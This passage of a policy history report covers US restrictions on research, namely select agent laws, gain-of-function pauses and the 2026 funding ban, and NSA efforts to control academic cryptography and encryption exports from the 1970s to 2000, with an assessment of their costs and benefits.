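The next scientists to face restrictions had plenty of funding. In 1995 an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to white supremacists used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law prevented him from owning them (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Congress responded in 1996 by ordering rules requiring laboratories to register before they sent or received certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents.

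In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, but the government knew only of those that had transferred it since 1997. New laws in 2001 and 2002 therefore required anyone who possessed a select agent to register. The laws also barred some people from access, including those with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism, and required a security check for everyone else.

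*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research from before and after these laws. It covered anthrax, the Ebola virus and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. The number of papers on the two restricted pathogens rose, and new scientists entered the field, although many soon left. But each paper cost much more to produce. Morse reports the figures below.

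| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unrestricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on select agents. The cost of research on the unrestricted bacterium also rose 1.5-fold. If select agent costs would have risen by the same factor anyway, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

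Even these smaller figures reflect more than the effects of the security rules. After the attacks, the biodefence budget of the NIH's infectious disease institute rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. Research output rarely grows that fast. If a field published 17 papers on $1 million and then 30 papers on $10 million, its output would fall from 17 papers per million dollars to three, the same fall as in anthrax research, without any new rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories.

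Judging by scientists' accounts, the rules almost certainly caused some of the increase. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. Army virologist Lisa Hensley said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance to enter the most secure laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they trained. The Army had added its own requirements to the federal ones, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter waits.

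The evidence on collaboration is mixed. Elizabeth Casman, who worked on the study, told Grant that the laws had inhibited joint work between American and foreign scientists. Yet Dias and colleagues found that such work increased on Ebola. On anthrax, it decreased only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least. Collaboration among institutions increased for both pathogens, perhaps because joining a registered laboratory was easier than building one.

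Germany passed no new security laws after 2001 and kept relying on its older safety rules. Comparing German and American laboratories might have separated the effect of the rules from that of the surge in American funding, though Germany had no comparable surge.

It is also unclear how much the rules improved safety. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010 and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but no similar record exists for earlier years. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the letters had presumably come from a federal laboratory, so registration alone would not have stopped the attack. Still, 93 per cent of researchers in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

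### The gain-of-function pauses

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011 teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin revealed that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work in January 2012. The pause lasted a year because governments needed longer to settle their safety and funding rules.

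In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists with existing or private money to pause voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects, then let ten resume. Five of the ten concerned MERS, including efforts to adapt the virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

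Eleven projects are too few to estimate statistically how much the pause harmed research. The exemptions must have reduced the harm to vaccine research, but the researchers who remained under the pause waited more than three years without knowing when it would end.

### Which features went with small losses

The recombinant DNA pause was short, scientists designed it, and graded rules replaced it. It seems to have done little harm to research, but because these three features occurred together, this case cannot show which mattered most. The 2012 flu research pause offers a little more evidence. Scientists declared that pause themselves too, but it ran six times longer than planned, which suggests that their participation keeps a pause short only if there is also an agreement on how to end it.

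A long restriction need not cause a lasting loss if other funders can step in. The limit on stem cell funding stayed in force until 2009, but American research had largely recovered by 2007. But scientists at less wealthy institutions had more trouble finding other funders.

Matching controls to risk probably mattered too. The 1976 guidelines let researchers do low-risk experiments on an ordinary lab bench. The select agent rules of 2005 applied the same controls to every listed pathogen, and a government advisory board found that this hampered work on the less dangerous ones. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to single out the most dangerous agents for extra security. No study has measured whether costs then fell for the other agents, which would be the most direct test of this approach.

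### The funding ban of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and write a new policy. The NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The projects were still suspended in September 2026. Critics doubt that the tuberculosis projects could start a pandemic, because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other suspended work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with pathogens.

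The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It permanently bans federal funding for some experiments instead of pausing it. The ban covers research that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or contagious, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. If an experiment might produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The review should normally take no more than 90 days. Purely computational research is generally exempt.

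The ban applies to any organism, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no list could cover every danger biologists might create. But this breadth also creates uncertainty. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years, which gives cautious researchers a reason to avoid even permitted work that resembles it.

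Other funders can help less than they did with stem cells. Private funding remains legal, and a complete ban would need an act of Congress, as Jones Day (2026) noted in November. But universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, and the government urges them to stop such work. Even institutions without federal funding may hurt their chances of getting it later if they do not set up similar oversight.

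The suspensions last until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to write that guidance, although Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) gives the limit as 120 days.

The NIH has proposed replacing its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA. The draft would also cover toxins and naturally occurring human pathogens (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says low-risk research would face fewer administrative requirements. The public comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

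## 1976–1991: the National Security Agency and academic cryptography

Biologists themselves called for the first limits on recombinant DNA research, but the National Security Agency (NSA) called for those on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects the American government's own. It had almost no competition in the United States until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish strong new methods. The agency tried to restrain them, as it reportedly did with AI companies in 2026. With the researchers, it relied mainly on persuasion, because the law gave it little power over people who had never seen classified information.

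### What public-key cryptography made possible

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, which is usually a string of digits. Until 1976, the sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so they had to meet or send a courier beforehand. If 1,000 people want to write privately to one another, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. Armies and embassies could manage this, but it was impractical for businesses that wanted to connect their computers to those of strangers.

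In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Suppose Ann and Bob start with two public numbers, 5 and 23. Ann secretly picks 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10. Bob secretly picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends Ann the remainder, 17. Ann then divides 17³ by 23, and Bob divides 10⁷ by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17, but not 3 or 7. She could find them by trial here, but nobody knew a practical way to find them when the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

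Diffie and Hellman also proposed giving each person a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key to decrypt those messages. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system of this kind. After *Scientific American* described it that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the full report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine.

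The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would learn from published research that their existing ones were weak. Researchers might also accidentally discover the principles behind American equipment, which was slow to replace. Wallerstein (1982) reported in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some machines dated from soon after the Second World War and that the agency was designing others to last until 2030. The NSA regarded the Diffie–Hellman method as classified, even though it accepted that the inventors had not used secret material. British government cryptographers had found much the same methods by 1974, but Britain kept them secret until 1997.

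### The key length of DES

The NSA's most effective intervention began before Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM eventually submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses also adopted.

Critics objected to the Data Encryption Standard's short key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, according to a declassified agency history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. The table shows how long it would take to try every key with chips that each test a million keys a second.

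| Key length | One chip | A million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 9 years | 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2,280 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 585,000 years | 7 months |

At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine for breaking DES would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist thought a $72 million machine could try every key in a day by 1990. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be secure enough for at least five to ten years. In 1998 a civil liberties group spent less than $250,000 building a machine that found a DES key in under three days.

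Bobby Inman, a naval intelligence officer who became the NSA's director in 1977, publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had weakened DES. Corrigan-Gibbs considers the denial misleading at best. Inman later said that the agency had wanted a cipher that would protect companies from competitors, but not from a country determined to break it.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would present more. Meyer argued that the institute and its speakers might be breaking the arms-export regulations (ITAR). He gave only his home address, but *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

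The munitions list included cipher machines and technical data about them, but it was unclear whether a lecture counted as an export. Three days before the October symposium, Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could legally publish and that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. The lawyer also recommended that Hellman present the work of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke, and the government took no action.

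In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that ITAR was unconstitutional insofar as it required permission to disclose cryptographic ideas that private researchers had developed. They thought a narrower system of review, with precise rules and procedural safeguards, might be lawful. The NSA's own lawyers disagreed. The opinion might have given researchers some comfort, but it became public only when a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

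### The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

Researchers who applied for patents faced a clearer legal threat, because the government still had its secrecy powers from the Second World War. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device with federal research money. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. In April 1978, Davida received a secrecy order issued at the NSA's request. Like wartime inventors, he risked prison and a fine if he disclosed the principles of his invention.

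The order was hard to obey in a university because Davida had to name the people who had received his technical report, and his department might have sent it to anyone who asked. His chancellor protested, newspapers across the country reported the case, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. He also said that the agency could not have sought an order if Davida had published in a journal.

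Carl Nicolai and his partners received a secrecy order in the same month as Davida. They had invented the phasorphone, which scrambled conversations on telephones and citizens' band radio. Time reported that the device cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the inventors had turned down research contracts and consulting work from the NSA. Several companies had already shown interest in the product, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

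NSA staff disagreed about whether the phasorphone should be under a secrecy order. The research and communications-security branches opposed the order, and one senior official pointed out that the inventors had used well-known techniques. The branch that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman sided with that branch, according to an agency history quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978 and granted the patent in 1980. Inman remarked that the publicity had helped to market the device. It may have, but the order had also kept the inventors from discussing the device freely with buyers for six months.

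The NSA then began requiring a board of senior staff to approve any request for a secrecy order. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### The dispute over research money

Davida's money had come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and expects scientists to publish the results. In 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told an NSF official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The official stopped making new grants in the field until the foundation's lawyers replied, six days later, that they could find no such law. NSA representatives made a similar claim in 1977. The foundation agreed to let the agency review proposals but refused to accept objections the agency did not explain.

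These reviews gave the NSA limited control, partly because nobody could predict what basic research would produce. The agency had approved an NSF proposal from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal was worded too generally for reviewers to spot the threat.

In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman called the next day and said the NSA wanted to pay for the work instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The NSF gave him a grant in December, but he had to report any findings that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to these terms when the NSF funded Rivest, and negotiated different wording before he received his grant in September 1981. The NSA began making its own unclassified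 grants in fiscal year 1982. These gave researchers another source of money and the agency more influence over what they studied.

### Inman's case for control

In a 1979 speech, Inman broke with the NSA's tradition of silence to make his case in public. Some people feared that the government had too much power over outside cryptologists, he said, but "my concern is that the government has too little". *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, calls the speech unprecedented.

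Inman argued that the United States could lose intelligence if American researchers published ways to attack the ciphers that foreign governments use. The NSA can read foreign messages only if their senders use ciphers it can break, and those governments could read the papers and switch to better ones. The agency could not prove the loss to the public without revealing which codes it had been reading. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the ideas published so far were not new to the government. His staff worried more about what the same researchers might discover over the next ten years.

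Inman thought outside research could benefit the government too, and he did not want to end it. He suggested restricting only a small core of information whose release would noticeably harm national security. The government would bear the burden of proof, a court would review its decisions, and anyone who lost money would receive prompt compensation. These terms were more generous than those of the Invention Secrecy Act. He also wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration would support them.

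Outsiders could not check how much harm publication would do. Inman proposed leaving that judgment to the House intelligence committee, whose members could see secret evidence. But the committee would also have had to weigh the harm from weak civilian encryption. Hellman had argued in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography would expose businesses to theft and citizens to surveillance, and so threaten national security too.

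Inman later moved towards Hellman's view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that people outside government had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so it damaged intelligence less than he had feared. If he faced the same decision again, he would ask how soon researchers could provide systems to protect companies' secrets. His admission is significant because he had led the campaign for control. But it does not prove that control was unnecessary, since export limits on encryption products and the NSA's influence over standards may have helped slow adoption.

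### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman's call for talks led the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's chief lawyer, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Davida was a member. Werner Baum, the first chairman, had been chancellor at Milwaukee when Davida received his secrecy order.

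None of the academics sought security clearance for the work, so they could not examine the NSA's evidence. They agreed to assume for the sake of discussion that some publications might harm national security. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge the need for secrecy and partly because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

In 1981 the group recommended a trial of such a scheme. The NSA would consult the professional societies on which subjects to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. It would promptly suggest any changes, deletions or delays and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the committee's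 advice or decline to take part.

Davida alone dissented. He argued that reviewers could not reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Wallerstein estimated that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share must have gone through review. But the NSA worried that someone might publish a major breakthrough before it could respond, since journals were considering the papers while it reviewed them. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman said it broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Davida had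 feared that it would become compulsory, but it never did.

### The growth of the field and the possible cost

In 1982 only a few dozen researchers worked openly on cryptography. An annual conference had begun in Santa Barbara, California, in 1981, followed by a European series in 1982 and an Asian one in 1991. Shamir moved to Israel, where in 1982 he broke a public-key system that Merkle and Hellman had published in 1978. Japan's telephone company published its own cipher in 1987, and researchers in Zurich designed another around 1990. By then, silencing American researchers would not have stopped new methods from appearing.

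This growth shows that the NSA failed to suppress the field, but not that its pressure did no harm. Banks and computer networks needed encryption more each year, so the field would probably have grown quickly anyway, and perhaps faster without the threats. The threats may also have drawn people to cryptography by making it famous. A difference-in-differences study could compare American cryptography before and after 1977 with a neighbouring subject such as error-correcting codes, but nobody seems to have done one. Foreign cryptography would be a less reliable comparison, because American pressure may have encouraged work abroad.

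Counts of papers and conferences also leave out people who chose another subject. The Senate committee found no government harassment but concluded that vague rules created uncertainty that "is not conducive to creative scholarly work". The researchers who publicly resisted had the support of rich universities, but Merkle and Pohlig still gave up their talks. Students elsewhere may have avoided cryptography without explaining why. A 1982 review described in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that secrecy would chill science and eventually weaken American security, but did not measure the effect.

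The clearest known loss came from the secrecy around DES. In 1990 Shamir and his student Eli Biham published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers that compares how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the method in 1974, had strengthened DES against it, and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academic researchers spent about 16 years without a basic tool for finding weak ciphers. The NSA may have used those years to read foreign messages, but nobody outside the agency can say how much it learned.

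## 1991–2017: export limits on encryption and hacking software

The NSA never gained legal control over academic papers on cryptography, but export law let it influence which products American companies sold. Companies could sell encryption of any strength in the United States, but for most of the 1990s they could easily export only weak encryption, and many gave their American customers the same weak product. The government lifted most of these limits in 2000. In 2015, many web servers still accepted the weak keys that programmers had added to comply with the limits.

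### Why encryption counted as a munition

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of cipher machines were governments and armed forces, so the United States put all cryptography on its munitions list, whatever its purpose. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how badly this suited software. Each sale of a munition needed its own licence, which could take weeks or months. The exporter also had to name the final customer, but software companies that sold through dealers often did not know who their customers were. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules.

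Exporters had few grounds for challenging the controls. Under the munitions law, officials did not have to consider whether comparable products were available from foreign suppliers, and courts could not review a decision to put a product on the munitions list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

The State Department could move civilian products to the Commerce Department's more flexible list, but it had no good way to tell which encryption products were civilian. A cipher that protects a bank's billion-dollar transfer will protect a top-secret message equally well. The government therefore based the decision on a cipher's strength, which it measured by key length.

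### What a 40-bit limit meant

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on faster approval for products that used two of the company's ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of n bits can take 2ⁿ values. The figures in the table are for chips that each test a million keys a second, as in the earlier table on DES.

| Key length | Possible keys | One chip | A million chips |
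|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,280 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

Diffie and Landau estimate that an ordinary personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. Such a key might protect a message that needed to stay secret for less than a week, but not a product plan or a medical record. Searching for a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work, and no imaginable computer could complete the search for a 128-bit key.

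Diffie and Landau think that encrypting even a few per cent of the world's traffic, with keys as weak as 40 bits, would have been a formidable obstacle for the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot sort them if they are unreadable. If only a few people encrypt, their messages stand out and the agency can record them all.

Public keys, such as those in RSA, must be much longer to give the same protection, because an attacker can find the private key by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every possible key. The usual export limit for these keys was 512 bits.

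### One weak version for everybody

No law restricted the encryption that Americans could use within the United States. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a separate, stronger version for the domestic market was expensive because the company had to build security into each version from the start and make sure the two could communicate. Selling two versions also showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that manufacturers often made only the weaker version.

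Netscape and Microsoft maintained two versions of their web browsers, one with 128-bit keys and one for export with 40-bit keys. Americans could still end up with weak encryption, because a connection could be no stronger than the weaker of the two computers allowed. In the late 1990s, 95 per cent of encrypted web connections could use only 512-bit RSA keys, according to *The sins of the 90s* (2024), a post by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein on the cr.yp.to blog.

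The export rules thus weakened security at home without any domestic ban, but they were not the only cause. Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid for a separate domestic version if American customers had wanted security badly enough.

### PGP

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill declared that the government should be able to obtain the readable text of messages. Zimmermann said he had shared PGP only with Americans, but copies soon spread around the world.

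US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not object, so anyone abroad could legally buy the book and turn it back into software.

PGP showed that the government could not contain a program that people could copy for free. But few people used it, and even supporters of strong encryption found it too difficult for anyone but an expert. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency worried much more about large companies than about small developers like Zimmermann, whom it expected to make mistakes it could exploit. PGP therefore got around the export rule but did not defeat its main purpose, which was to keep strong encryption out of products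 that millions of people used without thinking about encryption.

### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give the public strong encryption for telephone calls while letting the government decrypt them. Its 80-bit key was about 17 million times as hard to guess as a 56-bit one. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in separate parts and release the parts to investigators who had a court order. Using Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone bought it.

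In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, found a flaw in the system. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, call this the final blow to the chip. The idea behind it survived, and in 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the spare keys. It renamed the scheme "key recovery" and, for two years, let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery and showed progress every six months. More than 50 companies joined an alliance to work on it, though some had little wish to succeed. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, joined and then attacked the policy in the *New York Times*.

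Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including former officials, lobbyists and privacy campaigners. Most thought the decisive objection came from industry, which argued that foreigners would not buy products if the American government could get the keys. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it, which left little hope of a common international system. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, instead gave most weight to court rulings and public opposition. The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had led the lobbying they credited, but the date of the policy's collapse fits their account better than it fits the view that Blaze's discovery caused it.

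### Source code in court

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein had noticed that the rules allowed the export of hash functions but not of most encryption programs. A hash function reduces a file to a short fingerprint so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. He wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. After failing for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued in 1995.

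A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought that most people use encryption code to do a job, not to express ideas. The appeals court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules in January 2000 and then told Bernstein, who had brought the case, that he could post his code.

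Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but that he needed one for the programs themselves. He sued and lost in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it added that national security might still justify some limits. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the government's new export rules.

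Another court had reached the opposite result in 1996, when it dismissed a challenge by Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a disk of source code from a book that was already legal to export. The Supreme Court never took up the question, so the constitutional limits on such controls remain unsettled.

### The 1996 report and the government's retreat

Congress had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the whole policy. The council's panel had 16 members, many of them former officials. Thirteen received security clearances, so they could see the secret NSA evidence that the academics who studied the problem in 1980 had not seen. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended letting companies easily export products containing DES, and relaxing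 the controls gradually without abolishing them. The report is the best evidence that the secret case for strict limits was not overwhelming.

The administration did not accept this advice at once. At the end of 1996, it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but waived the usual requirement to consider whether similar products were available abroad and gave the Justice Department a vote on policy. It then loosened the rules in steps.

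| Date | What became easier to export |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products from companies that promised key recovery; any key length with key recovery |
| May 1997 | Any key length for products designed for financial transactions |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without a promise; any key length for American companies' foreign subsidiaries, insurers and health organisations |
| January 2000 | Any key length for private customers; retail products for anyone |
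| October 2000 | Any key length for all customers, including governments, in 23 countries |

Seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained excluded in January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for technical review and report some sales afterwards. The government could also still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

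The administration had tried to get other countries to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 it persuaded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, to control mass-market encryption with keys above 64 bits, but each member could decide how to apply the rule. Europeans were also learning about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, which gave their governments a reason to want stronger encryption. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners, and the United States matched it a month later.

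Pressure at home mattered too. A bill to loosen the rules had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members, although two committees had rewritten it to allow strict controls. Diffie and Landau add that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but could not do so if export rules discouraged companies from making it secure. The NSA itself came to support looser rules in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

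### Counting foreign products and lost sales

In May 1999, researchers led from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). They also judged that foreign and American products were of similar quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the work, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, an American security company.

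The count is strong evidence that buyers abroad could get strong encryption from foreign suppliers, so refusing an American company an export licence would often change only who made the sale. It is much weaker evidence that the rules caused foreign companies to enter the market. An earlier survey had found 656 foreign products in December 1997, but it had also found 963 American ones, and the internet was creating demand everywhere. The researchers found the additional 149 foreign products in three weeks of searching, and a longer search would have found more. The count also did not consider how many people used each product.

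Forecasts of lost sales were even less reliable. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in 1998 that the export controls could cost the United States up to $96 billion over five years (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). That is about $19 billion a year, twice Finan's estimate for all American national security export controls in 1985, before adjusting for inflation. The institute estimated that a key escrow system would add $44 billion, or nearly $9 billion a year, while the Congressional Budget Office had put the cost of requiring escrow at $200 million to $2 billion a year. The two bodies may have counted different costs, but the size of the gap suggests that the institute's $96 billion estimate is unreliable too.

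The government's own study had the opposite bias, since the Commerce Department and the NSA ran the controls they were assessing. In 1996 they found that American software still dominated world markets, but conceded that the rules might have discouraged American companies from improving their products' security. They also found that customers, who could not test encryption themselves, sometimes chose a foreign product because it was labeled as having a stronger cipher.

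### Companies and programmers outside American law

Some foreign companies used the American rules to promote their own products. Data Fellows of Finland told customers that its products offered much more security than American ones under export restrictions. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold software that rerouted the traffic of 40-bit American browsers through its own 128-bit program. In India, a defence research organisation warned in January 1999 that exportable American products were too weak. The official commission that received the warning replied that it might require banks to buy Indian security software.

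Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the clearest example of a firm that benefited from the export limits. It broke into online banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of Europe's internet banking market, according to a committee that advised the Commerce Department. Encryption provided at most a tenth of its revenue, so the export rule had cost American companies sales of banking software as well as of encryption.

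The success of Check Point, an Israeli company that led the firewall market, is harder to attribute to the export rules. In early 1999 it earned 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States, where its American competitors could legally sell strong encryption. Some of its customers may have wanted one product for offices in several countries, but Check Point was evidently competitive even where the rules gave it no direct advantage.

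American companies also moved some work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues found that RSA, Sun and PGP's company had bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where American export rules did not apply. According to Computerwoche's *Porn out, encryption in*, RSA bought a Japanese company in late 1997 and turned it into a subsidiary not subject to those rules.

Open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and change, were even harder to control. Americans could export an operating system without encryption, and foreign programmers could add it. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, a free library for encrypting web traffic, and others developed it into OpenSSL, which much of the world's web later relied on. In 2000 the American government chose Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgians, to replace DES. The choice shows that the United States had lost any monopoly on the necessary skill, but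 it does not prove that export rules drove talent away, since researchers in Europe had been building on published work for 20 years.

Overall, the rules helped foreign security companies establish themselves and reduced American companies' sales somewhat. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds some evidence that the rules significantly harmed the American software industry. But American companies continued to dominate operating systems, browsers and databases, so the harm seems to have been concentrated in security products and in others, such as banking software, whose customers insisted on security.

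### What the government gained from delay

The government had a case for export limits even if they only delayed the spread of encryption, because each year that most messages remained readable helped the NSA and police who relied on wiretaps. In the early 1990s the FBI feared that encryption would give criminals an electronic sanctuary. Baker argued in 2021 that criminals and terrorists were misusing strong encryption much as the NSA had predicted.

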